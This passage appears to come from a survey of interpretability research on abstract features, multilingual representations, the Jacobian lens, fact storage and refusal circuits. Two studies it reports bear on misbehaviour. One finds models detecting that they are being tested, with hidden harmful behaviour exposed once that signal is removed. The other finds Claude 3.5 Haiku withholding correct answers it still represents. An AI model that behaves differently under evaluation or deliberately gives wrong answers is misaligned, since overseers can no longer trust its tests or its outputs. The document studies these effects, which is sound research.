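There is also a mathematical reason to expect abstract features later than input features. Suppose that mixing A with B is dangerous and so is mixing C with D, whereas A with D and C with B are harmless. A feature receives a contribution $u$ from the first ingredient, $w$ from the second and a constant $c$, and is active if the total $h$ is above zero. Whatever the contributions are,

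$$h(A,B) + h(C,D) = u_A + w_B + u_C + w_D + 2c = h(A,D) + h(C,B)$$

If the feature is active on both dangerous pairs, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right is positive too. The feature must then also be active on a harmless pair.

Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint. Their own example is addition: a feature for "the sum is 5" that is active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would also have to be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The chemical version is only an illustration, and not every set of products works as an example. Bleach with ammonia and peroxide with vinegar are both dangerous, but so is bleach with vinegar.

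The model can get around the constraint with an intermediate step. One feature responds only to A with B, like the simple neuron for bleach with ammonia, and another responds only to C with D. A later feature adds the two, so it responds to both dangerous pairs and neither harmless pair. Claude 3.5 Haiku has an intermediate feature like this for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which feeds into features for the sum.

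This argument explains why a general danger feature might need features for particular pairs before it, but the extra step takes only one of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers. The argument also assumes that each ingredient contributes the same amount whichever other ingredient it is paired with. Attention can break that assumption, because the amount of information it moves from one word to another depends on both words.

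The rest of the delay probably comes from other processing that has to happen first. In the French version of the antonym request, for example, the word "contraire" spans several tokens, which the model has to combine before its multilingual features for opposites become active.

### The translation test

Translations of a paragraph have the same content but mostly different tokens. A feature active on all of them probably responds to their content, and researchers can check for such features at every layer without labelling anything.

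Lindsey and colleagues did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku with paragraphs on a wide range of topics, which Claude translated into French and Chinese. For each version and layer, they recorded the set $F$ of features that were active anywhere in the paragraph. They then divided the number of shared features by the number active in either version:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|F_1 \cap F_2|}{|F_1 \cup F_2|}$$

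If an English paragraph and its French translation each activate 300 features, and 100 of these are shared, the overlap is 100 out of 500 distinct features, or 20%. Some features are active on almost any text, so the researchers also measured the overlap between unrelated paragraphs as a baseline.

The features at the beginning and end of the model were highly specific to one language, while those in the middle were shared much more across languages. Claude 3.5 Haiku also shared more features across languages than a smaller model did. The increase was especially clear for the English-Chinese and French-Chinese pairs, which don't share an alphabet.

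Translation leaves digits and many names unchanged, so a paragraph and its translation can share features even without abstraction. The baseline doesn't remove this effect, because unrelated paragraphs mention different names and numbers. But features for names and digits should be common in early layers, where the overlap was low, so they are unlikely to explain the rise in overlap in the middle layers.

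A more serious limitation is that the measure treats weak and strong features alike and ignores whether either affects the output. For the three antonym prompts, in English, French and Chinese, Lindsey and colleagues examined both which features were active and how much they influenced the output. Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three pruned graphs. The languages seem to share more of their representation than of the computation that produces the answer. The edit that replaced antonym features with synonym features in all three languages is still good evidence that they share some of both.

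### Models trained with less English

English dominates the training data of most models, so the shared features might depend on having one dominant language. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested this by training models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. The share of English ranged from 90% to 20%, and the other four languages split the rest equally. Another model was trained without English.

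They trained CLTs on these models and scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread over the languages. The score uses the entropy measure that Heap and colleagues applied to tokens. It is calculated from the share of a feature's active passages in each language and is divided by $\ln 5$ so that it runs from 0 to 1.

A feature scores 0 if it is active in only one language, 0.43 if it is equally active in two, and 1 if it is equally active in all five. To get a value for each layer, the researchers weighted the features by how often they were active.

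In the 12-layer models, the score was low in the early layers, rose sharply in the middle and fell again towards the output, whatever the share of English. The model without English had the same pattern, with a peak in layers 5 and 6. Meta's Llama 3.2 1B also showed this pattern.

A feature for commas could score close to 1, so a high score does not prove abstraction. But such features should raise the score in early layers rather than in the middle, as with names and digits in the translation test. CLTs can also skip steps and place a feature too early, but that bias would not produce a peak halfway through the model.

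The pattern was absent in a 4-layer model, where all layers had similar scores. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that a model needs a minimum size before separate stages appear. That is plausible, but the difference might come from the data, because they trained the small models on simple children's stories and the 12-layer models on web text.

They also describe the shared space as a property of the architecture. The model trained without English is strong evidence that the space doesn't depend on English, but every model in the study learned from several languages, so the study can't separate the effect of the architecture from the effect of multilingual training in general.

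Some details fit the three-stage picture less well. When a word was a single token, layer 0 sometimes linked it to its equivalents in other languages. The tokenizer often split Arabic words into small fragments, which the model was still reassembling up to layer 3. Circuits for function words such as articles stayed largely language-specific throughout. The depth at which a feature becomes abstract therefore depends on the word and the language as well as the model.

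### Whether models think in English

Wendler and colleagues (2024) read next-token predictions directly from the middle layers of models working in other languages, and found that English words often appeared before words of the target language. Schut and colleagues (2025) reported that models tend to use English-like representations. Harrasse and colleagues cite both papers as evidence that models work through English internally. Lindsey and colleagues interpret Wendler's results as pointing to a middle position, in which the representations are multilingual but lie closest to English.

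Lindsey and colleagues think that Claude 3.5 Haiku's middle layers use genuinely multilingual features, but that English is the default output. The multilingual features for saying "large" often have stronger direct connections to the English words "large" and "big" than to their equivalents in other languages. Output in other languages depends more on additional features that promote words in that language. Part of the English path works by double inhibition, in which features for an English opening quotation mark suppress features that would otherwise suppress "large".

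This could reconcile the findings. If a feature has a stronger direct connection to the English word, a researcher who converts the middle-layer vector straight into tokens will see English, even when the feature itself is language-neutral, like the synonym features that produced French and Chinese answers.

In Harrasse and colleagues' models, the overlap between English features and those of the other languages rose from 77% to 84% as the share of English in the training data increased. A model doesn't need English to form a shared space, but training on a lot of English seems to move that space closer to English.

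### Where the pattern is less regular

Language is one kind of surface form. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied another, the words that fill a pattern. The pattern ABBA, for example, can appear as "cat dog dog cat" or as "oil pig pig oil". They trained a probe to recognise six such patterns in one vocabulary and tested it on another with no words in common. The probe used only what each layer added to the residual stream.

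In Qwen3-8B, the probe was most accurate in the middle layers. A second probe, for the identity of the last visible word, was less accurate over the same range. Because both probes use only what a layer adds to the residual stream, this suggests that the middle layers add more information about the pattern and less about the word. Information about the word may well still be in the residual stream from earlier layers.

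However, a probe could get half the answers right on this test by detecting only how a pattern begins. Each sequence contains two complete examples and the first three words of a third, and the six patterns begin in only three ways (AAB, ABA and ABB). The probe could therefore reach 50% without using the complete examples, so only accuracy above that shows that a layer carries the whole rule.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for attention heads that combine information and heads that mostly preserve it. They inferred each head's role from how the strength of each pair of heads varied over time while the models solved ten school mathematics problems. The combining heads clustered in the middle of Qwen3-8B. In Qwen3-4B they appeared somewhat earlier, and in Llama 3.1 8B they alternated with preserving heads. Gemma 3 12B had a broader, noisier profile, and the direction of its updates fluctuated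 from layer to layer.

Zhang and colleagues interpret all of these as the same pattern, because in every model the combining heads were mostly away from the outermost layers. This is a weak requirement, since most layers are not outermost. Removing the combining heads from Gemma lowered its accuracy more than removing random heads, and removing the preserving heads lowered it least. The combining heads therefore matter for the task, but this doesn't show that they build abstract representations or that abstraction happens in one place.

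Studies of the geometry of activations have linked abstraction to opposite patterns in the middle layers. The intrinsic dimension of a set of activations is roughly the number of independent ways in which nearby points differ. Zhang and colleagues found that it falls in the middle layers and take this as a sign that the model has compressed words into rules. Cheng and colleagues had earlier found that it peaks at intermediate depth in several language models, and also linked this to abstraction. Both could be right about their own data, because the two studies used different text and Zhang and colleagues used only the states from which a model predicts its next token while solving mathematics problems. But if a rise and a fall both count as evidence of abstraction, intrinsic dimension alone is not a useful test for it.

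Some abstract information is clearest in the later layers. In Zeng and Wang's game with a hidden rule, the difference between sessions with and without inference was largest in the last third of the layers. The rule was an abstract property, but the model also had to turn it into a choice between left and right, which might explain why the difference was largest so late.

The middle layers may look more special than they are because many researchers, including Templeton and colleagues, extracted features from only one layer near the middle. Results from one layer can't show that other layers have fewer abstract features. The translation test and the multilingual CLTs are better evidence because they apply the same measure to every layer.

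### What late layers do with abstract content

The late layers have to combine a language-independent feature for "large" with the language of the text to produce a token. Harrasse and colleagues traced much of this step to a small number of late features, each active on 50–100% of the tokens in its language. They switched off one language's features and added another's, taken from a translated prompt. The word in the new language moved up the model's ranking substantially, but making it the top prediction usually took further changes.

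Harrasse and colleagues also found that features changed most in the late layers when they fine-tuned a model on Arabic, Chinese or German alone and updated its cross-layer transcoder to match. Weak performance in a language may therefore come partly from converting concepts into words, even when the model shares those concepts across languages. The tokenizer also contributed, because it split text in some languages into smaller fragments than in others.

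The model must also avoid outputting every concept it has computed. In an example from Lindsey and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes (4 + 5) * 3 with 27. By default, the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer "9". But when other features indicate that a multiplication follows, the features for 4 + 5 also contribute to computing 27. An abstract feature can thus promote a particular word and contribute to a further step at once, and the context determines which effect is stronger.

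### The Jacobian lens and the workspace

Researchers can interpret the middle layers by their effects on later words. The simplest way is the logit lens, which multiplies a middle-layer vector by the final output matrix as if no layers remained. It often produces meaningless words when applied to earlier layers, because the model represents information differently there.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a study from Anthropic, corrects for this with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The researchers measured how a small change to the vector $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ changes the final-layer vector, at the same position and all later ones. They averaged this over positions and a thousand prompts:

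$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here $t$ is the position of the change and $t'$ the position of the effect. The matrix $J_\ell$ stands in for all the remaining layers. Applying it to a vector and then using the model's normal output step gives a ranked list of tokens:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

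where $W_U$ is the output matrix, norm is the usual rescaling and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The averaging matters because a direction can promote a word in one unusual context by accident. If it raises the score of "danger" by 0.3 in nearly every context, the average keeps the effect. If it raises the score in half of them and lowers it equally in the others, the effect cancels out.

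When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. The J-lens list included "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. In other examples, the list showed that the model had detected a bug in code or identified the function of a protein from its sequence.

The lists were noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model. Coherent concepts appeared after that, and in the last few layers the lists showed the predicted next token instead. This pattern looks much like the translation profile, although the method is entirely different.

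However, some of the early noise may come from the lens itself. A linear approximation must cover more layers when it starts earlier, so it can fail even if the model already has an abstract representation. In August 2026, Blank, Bhatia and Nanda developed a variant called the R-lens that gives clearer readings in early layers. The J-lens therefore can't establish which layer a concept first exists in.

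Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the J-lens concepts to the global workspace proposed in neuroscience, which makes a small selection of the brain's information available to many separate processes. The paper relates this to the brain activity that people can describe, control and reason with. It takes no position on whether models have subjective experience, and notes that information passes through a transformer once rather than in loops as in the brain.

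To test the comparison, the researchers checked whether the model could report these concepts, hold them in mind when asked, reason with them and use them flexibly across tasks. When they suppressed the concepts, the model still wrote fluently and made many automatic inferences, but it did worse at more complex internal reasoning. Most of the model's features lie outside this set, so the workspace is a small part of what the middle layers contain.

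In safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the J-lens lists when the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested. Removing the representations of these words sometimes exposed hidden harmful behaviour. This is better evidence than the lists alone, because the abstract content affected what the model did.

A training experiment also supports the link between what a model might say and how it reasons. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved even without interruptions, and words like "honest" appeared in the lists. Ablating these new representations removed most of the improvement.

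*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) also places the finding in a band of intermediate layers. Dehaene and Naccache wrote this commentary during exchanges with one of the researchers, and the study changed partly in response to their questions. The commentary is a useful outside assessment, but not an independent replication.

For the cleaning request, the J-lens could show when a warning first forms. The study compared models before and after their final training and found that, after it, safety concerns began to appear while the model was still reading the user's message. If the J-lens showed "toxic" at the word "ammonia", that would fit a danger signal, but it would be ambiguous because ammonia is toxic by itself. The J-lens has one direction for each token, so it has no direction for "danger of mixing these two products".

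### Concepts that no single token names

Combining the directions of several tokens doesn't solve this. Averaging the directions for "black" and "hole", for example, gives the same result for "black hole" and "hole black". In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) avoid the problem by having the model process the whole phrase. Their method, Concept Lens, proposes phrases and then scores them.

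The method proposes phrases by taking tokens from the J-lens list as possible first words. Given the original prompt, the model completes each word, so "black" might become "black hole" or "black coffee". The scoring doesn't use the completion's probability, because a plausible completion could come from the prompt alone.

To score a phrase $C$, the researchers place it in a fixed text that asks the model to remember the concept and then states that Paris is the capital of France. They record the activations $h_t(C)$ during the unrelated sentence about Paris, subtract the usual activation $\mu_t$ at each position and take a weighted average:

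$$v_C = \sum_t \alpha_t\,\big(h_t(C) - \mu_t\big)$$

The weights $\alpha_t$ sum to 1. Only the phrase changes from one text to the next, so $v_C$ should mostly represent the phrase. The method then finds the vector at the layer of interest that has the most similar effect on the final layer, and compares the direction of that effect with the direction of the original activation's effect. It ranks phrases and single tokens together.

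The researchers first checked whether $v_C$ preserves meaning. They split each of 500 single-token words into two fragments, such as "air" and "port" for "airport", and compared each resulting vector with the J-lens directions of all 500 words. It matched the right word in 98.0–99.8% of cases, versus 66.8% for the best method based on the fragments' own directions.

The main test used 2,400 incomplete sentences, each of which requires an unstated concept to complete. For example, completing one description with "event horizon" requires the concept of a black hole. The method counted as successful if the concept ranked in the top ten at any layer in a chosen middle band.

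| Model | Found with J-lens | Found with R-lens | R-lens, correct phrase supplied | Successful swaps with R-lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 61.9% | 95.9% | 43.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 37.4% | 52.6% | 90.6% | 42.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 31.5% | 55.7% | 90.5% | 43.2% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 23.1% | 40.3% | 90.6% | 18.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.5% | 61.8% | 81.8% | 59.4% |

Scores were much higher when the researchers supplied the correct phrase, so the main difficulty is proposing it. This matters less for a known hazard, because a researcher can add "toxic mixture" to the candidate phrases by hand.

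The last column comes from a causal test. The researchers removed one concept's direction and added another's, without changing the prompt. They counted a swap as successful if the answer that fits the new concept entered the top ten and the original answer left it. Random directions met this standard in at most 1.6% of cases. Many swaps failed, though, so the derived direction often captures only part of what the model uses.

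Gong and colleagues also found differences that did not appear in the model's answers. Llama 3.1 8B answered "Noor is the youngest" to two versions of a puzzle, one of them contradictory. The top phrase described a contradiction between the statements only in the contradictory version. In another pair, "humour or irony" ranked 3rd for a sarcastic remark and 4,930th for a sincere one with the same wording. These are selected examples, but they are close to the tests needed for the cleaning feature, in which the words stay the same and the meaning changes.

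The study provides little evidence about where abstraction happens, because the researchers chose each model's middle band beforehand and searched only there. "Middle" is also a loose term, since they read "black hole" from layer 24 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, in the last third of the model.

They also acknowledge that a sentence may imply a concept that the model never represents. A model could have memorised the phrase that leads to "event horizon" without representing a black hole. Finding no black hole concept would then be correct, but the test would count it as a failure.

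## What do abstract features show about a model's knowledge of the world?

Even if the danger feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku responds to the danger in any wording and helps cause the refusal, it would still be unclear what knowledge the feature depends on. The model might have memorised a phrase from safety warnings, it might have stored the fact that these two products are dangerous together, or it might infer the danger from what the products contain.

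### A phrase, a fact or an inference

These explanations predict the same behaviour for bleach and ammonia but different behaviour for less familiar pairs. A memorised phrase helps only when the text resembles the warnings. A stored fact works in any wording but covers only the pairs the model has learned. An inference extends to pairs that no training text mentioned, provided the model has learned what the products contain and which ingredients react.

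| Text | Remembered phrase | Stored fact | Inference from the contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Never mix bleach with ammonia." | Active | Active | Active |
| A rare dangerous pair, such as bleach with an acidic rust remover | Inactive | Active only if the model has learned about this pair | Active |
| Brand names of a bleach and an ammonia cleaner | Inactive, unless warnings name the brands | Active only if the model has learned about these brands | Active if the model has learned what they contain |
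| "Never mix bleach with water." | Probably active | Inactive | Inactive |

The harmless pair in the last row matters because a feature that responds to any two cleaning products would also be active on the rare pair and the brand names.

Every inference also uses stored facts. A model could make a very short inference by replacing each brand name with its main ingredient and then retrieving the fact about bleach and ammonia. A stricter test would state each product's contents in the prompt: "Product A contains ammonia and product B contains soap. She mixed product A with bleach." In a second version, she mixes product B with bleach. The two texts differ by one letter and the model can't have stored anything about either product, so a feature that is active only on the first must depend on the stated contents.

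Lindsey and colleagues report no tests with rare pairs, brand names or harmless pairs, so their study of the refusal does not distinguish between the three explanations. The danger features also cover related products such as vinegar, but household warnings mention vinegar too. The request for an advertisement isn't worded as a warning, which is slight evidence against a memorised sentence, although "bleach and ammonia" is itself a familiar phrase.

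### Where models store facts

Research on stored facts began well before attribution graphs. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, described each MLP layer as a memory. Leaving out constant terms, its output is

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

where $f$ is the threshold function. Each neuron $i$ has a key $k_i$, the direction to which it responds, and a value $v_i$, the vector it adds when active. In their illustration, one key responds to text that describes a period of time and ends in "a", and its value promotes "while". A stored fact about cleaning products could have a key for bleach with ammonia and a value that signals danger.

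Geva and colleagues took 160 keys from a 16-layer model and asked graduate students to find patterns in the 25 passages that activated each key most. The students found at least one pattern for every key. In layers 1–9, most patterns were shallow, such as passages ending in "substitutes". Layers 10–16 had more patterns based on meaning, such as passages about television shows.

Each key had 3.6 patterns on average, so a key is usually not a record of one fact. Hundreds of neurons in a layer are also active at once. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual value, so the layer's output depends on combining the values. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also treats neurons as keys and values, and reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

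Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a method they called causal tracing to try to find where a model recalls a particular fact. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its activations. They then added random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, which made the answer, "Seattle", less likely. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one activation to its original value and measured how much of the answer's probability came back.

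Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring the MLPs' contributions recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with up to 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues proposed that middle MLP layers retrieve properties of the subject and that attention in later layers copies them to the end of the prompt.

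To test this, they rewrote single facts in one MLP layer with a method called ROME. If $W$ is the layer's output matrix, $k_*$ the key for the subject and $v_*$ a value that produces the new answer, the edited matrix is

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ describes how keys vary in ordinary text. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. In the simplest case, where $C$ is the identity matrix and all keys have length 1, the output for another key $k$ changes by $(k_* \cdot k)(v_* - Wk_*)$. The output doesn't change for a key at right angles to $k_*$, and for a key with a cosine similarity of 0.1 it changes by a tenth as much as the output for $k_*$. An edit to one fact can therefore affect other facts whose keys overlap with $k_*$.

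The edited model gave the new answer for 99.8% of 10,000 test facts. On harder, deliberately false statements, the edits also carried over to new wordings and stayed specific to the subject.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that changing a fact by editing a layer doesn't show that the layer stored the original fact. They traced where 652 facts seemed to be stored in GPT-J, a 28-layer model, and edited each fact at several layers. Many facts seemed to be stored outside the layers that researchers usually edit, yet editing the usual layers still worked. At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing result and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

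These percentages need careful interpretation, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Much of the variation probably comes from that one layer, which leaves little for tracing to explain across the others. The high scores still support Hase and colleagues' main point that if an edit works at almost any layer, its success is poor evidence of where the model stored the original fact. All layers add to the same residual stream, so a new association in one layer can presumably outweigh an old one in another.

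Hase and colleagues still consider causal tracing a reasonable way to find where information is present. For the cleaning request, a successful intervention on the danger group shows that the group can affect the refusal, but it doesn't show which weights hold the knowledge.

### Maps of places and dates

Models may also hold knowledge in a form more like a map than a list of facts. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of 39,585 places through the Llama-2 models and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. In the 70-billion-parameter model, a linear probe at 60% of the depth explained 91% of the variance in the coordinates, and a more flexible nonlinear probe explained 93%. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Probes for dates, such as the year a historical figure died, showed the same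 pattern.

A probe could produce this map even if the model had no map of its own. If the model has a separate feature for each country, the probe can learn each country's coordinates from its training labels and place every city at its country's centre. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left one country at a time out of the training data and tested the probe on it. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. A score of 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For the largest model, this error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out.

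The probes put countries left out of their training data in roughly the right direction but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has its own spatial coordinates. It is weak because features for larger regions could have the same effect. They also note that probes may be able to read a map that the model doesn't use.

Later work asks how much of the map could come from simple statistics of text. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) derives such shapes from the fact that names of nearby places, or of nearby dates, tend to occur together. An invented example with four seasons shows why. Suppose each season's name occurs near itself with frequency 3, near the neighbouring seasons with frequency 2 and near the opposite season with frequency 1. Place the seasons on a circle:

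$$p_{\text{spring}} = (1, 0), \quad p_{\text{summer}} = (0, 1), \quad p_{\text{autumn}} = (-1, 0), \quad p_{\text{winter}} = (0, -1)$$

The frequency for any two seasons $j$ and $k$ is then $2 + p_j \cdot p_k$. If a word-vector model's dot products match these frequencies minus the constant 2, the model must arrange the seasons in this circle, possibly rotated or reflected, even without any information about the Earth's orbit.

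The paper proves its results for simple word-vector models and finds that the predictions also hold for larger language models. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries and derives the circle of fifths, a standard arrangement of musical keys, from the statistics of chords.

*World Properties without World Models* (2026) looks for geography in static word vectors, which give each word the same vector in every sentence. The vectors for words such as "dengue" and "madagascar" were more similar to those for the names of places further south. A place name's similarity to many individual words correlated with the place's latitude or longitude, by up to 0.45, although none of those words is a coordinate. A probe can combine many such associations into a rough map.

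This weakens the case for treating a decoded map as a model of the world, but the map can still be accurate. People mention nearby places together partly because they are near each other, so how often two places appear together in text carries information about geography. Testing whether the model also reasons with the map requires interventions, such as those that moved a point around the weekday circle.

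Static vectors can explain less of the cleaning case. Co-occurrence could make the vector for "ammonia" similar to the one for "toxic", but that vector is the same whether or not the sentence also mentions bleach.

### A diagnosis that the prompt never names

Lindsey and colleagues tested a case in which the prompt never mentions the important concept, preeclampsia, a serious complication of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. They described a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and mildly raised liver enzymes. They then asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which one other symptom to ask about. Its most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both signs of preeclampsia.

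The prompt doesn't contain the word "preeclampsia", but features for preeclampsia were active, including some that respond most strongly to the word itself. In the attribution graph, features for the patient's condition increased the activity of the preeclampsia features. Pregnancy had the strongest influence, followed by blood pressure. The preeclampsia features then increased the activity of features for further symptoms. Features for disorders of the bile ducts and gallbladder, another possible diagnosis, were also active.

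Lindsey and colleagues then set the preeclampsia features to minus twice their original strength. This suppressed the features for other preeclampsia symptoms, and the model's output changed to a question about decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem. The model's explanation changed to match. Simply damaging the model would be unlikely to produce a sensible question for the competing diagnosis.

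This is better evidence of inference than the cleaning case, because several findings together point to a concept that isn't mentioned in any of them. But the researchers describe the symptoms as "textbook", and the model's training data may have included many similar cases. The model could have stored a link from each symptom to the diagnosis and added them up. Describing a male patient with the same symptoms would test whether the model combines them properly, because the preeclampsia features should then be inactive.

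A less clear example shows why such checks are useful. For a 45-year-old man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model asked about chest pain, which helps distinguish heart failure from acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. As expected, features for heart failure received input from the ankle and breathing symptoms. The features for acute coronary syndrome received only weak input from the listed symptoms, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the model was weighing the two diagnoses.

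### Familiar names and missing facts

A model can also represent whether it is likely to have a fact. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. For each SAE feature, they then compared how often it was active on the two groups:

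$$s = f_{\text{known}} - f_{\text{unknown}}$$

A feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85, the difference between the two. To find general features, the researchers looked for ones that scored well even on their worst type of name. The best were in the middle layers, and in Gemma 2 2B the scores levelled off around layer 9. One feature was active on the real film "12 Angry Men" and another on the non-existent "20 Angry Men".

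The researchers steered these features in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Activating the unknown-name feature made the model refuse almost every question, even one about a famous basketball player. Activating the known-name feature made the model generate false facts about a made-up player, but reduced refusals only slightly on average. Activating the unknown-name feature also reduced attention to the name in later heads, some of which normally retrieve facts about it. The steering vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream vector, so the effects may be larger than in ordinary use.

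Lindsey and colleagues found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In conversations, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default, and unfamiliar names strengthen it. For Michael Jordan, features for the player activate "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball". For the invented name Michael Batkin, the "can't answer" features stay active, and the model responds with an apology.

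When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, the probability that the model would start a refusal fell from 99.7% to 9%, and "Chess" became the most likely answer, at 51%. In the reverse experiment, activating the "unknown name" features for Jordan did not cause a refusal at any strength that left the model working normally, so the circuit is only part of the explanation.

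The default can also fail without intervention. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar. Suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline. Asked the same question about Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study, the model declined without intervention. Activating the features made it invent a book called "The Batson Principle".

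In the Karpathy case, at least, the features seem to track whether the name is familiar rather than whether the model has the requested fact. Ferrando and colleagues' definition doesn't separate the two, because a model usually has more facts about familiar names. A model could make the same sort of mistake about a cleaning brand if it recognised the name but had no information about the ingredients.

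Other features seem to track uncertainty about the answer itself. In an older, smaller Gemma chat model, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature just before the answer that separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.73, which is clearly better than chance but would miss many errors. In ordinary text, the feature was active on phrases such as "remains under investigation".

### From separate harms to a harmful request

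If Lindsey and colleagues are right that fine-tuning combines what a model has learned about separate harms into a general signal, the refusal in the cleaning example depends on two stages of training. The model could have learned that mixing bleach with ammonia is dangerous from ordinary safety information in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, and would then have learned to refuse during fine-tuning.

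Besides the connections from specific harm features to general ones, the researchers point out that dictionaries they trained only on pretraining data contained very few refusal features.

The lack of refusal features is weaker evidence than it looks. A dictionary learns features from the text it receives, and ordinary text contains few exchanges in which an assistant refuses a request, so the dictionary could lack refusal features even if the model had them. The connections in the finished model also don't show the order in which the model learned them. Following the same features through successive versions of the model would be a more direct test.

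Ferrando and colleagues provide some indirect support. They used SAEs trained on the base model, the version before chat fine-tuning, yet the features controlled refusals in the chat model. Fine-tuning had apparently reused an existing signal. But those refusals were about missing knowledge, and refusals of harmful requests may work differently.

### Correct answers that the model withholds

In preliminary work from November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku gives wrong answers to questions it can answer. They wrote 129 questions with two possible answers each, and the model answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement that the user intended to do harm, its accuracy fell to 48.1%.

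A score of 48.1% is close to what guessing would produce. If the model had recognised the right answer every time and deliberately chosen the other, it would have scored near zero. It could still have scored 48.1% by withholding the right answer on some questions and not on others.

One feature normally marks the correct answer. It was weaker overall when the harmful statement was added, but its total activity was still higher on the correct option than on the incorrect one in 93% of cases. So the model usually still represented which answer was right, even though it chose that answer less than half the time. A wrong answer alone is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

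The information seems to get lost in the attention heads. Normally, certain heads find the correct option and carry its letter forward. With the harmful statement, a feature for refusing and offering an alternative interacts with features for harmful phrases and makes these heads attend less to the correct option. They then often pick up the wrong letter.

Suppressing the refusal feature alone restored accuracy to 93%. Increasing the harm signal on the incorrect option restored it to 81%, presumably because the heads avoided that option instead. Reducing the harm signal on the correct option did not work consistently. The researchers suggest that the model may spread its assessment of harm over many layers, so suppressing one feature isn't enough.

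The base model still got every question right when the harmful statement was added, so the behaviour appeared only after further training. This fits the proposal that fine-tuning connects existing knowledge of harm to refusals. But the researchers leave open whether fine-tuning created the mechanism or only extended one that the base model already had.
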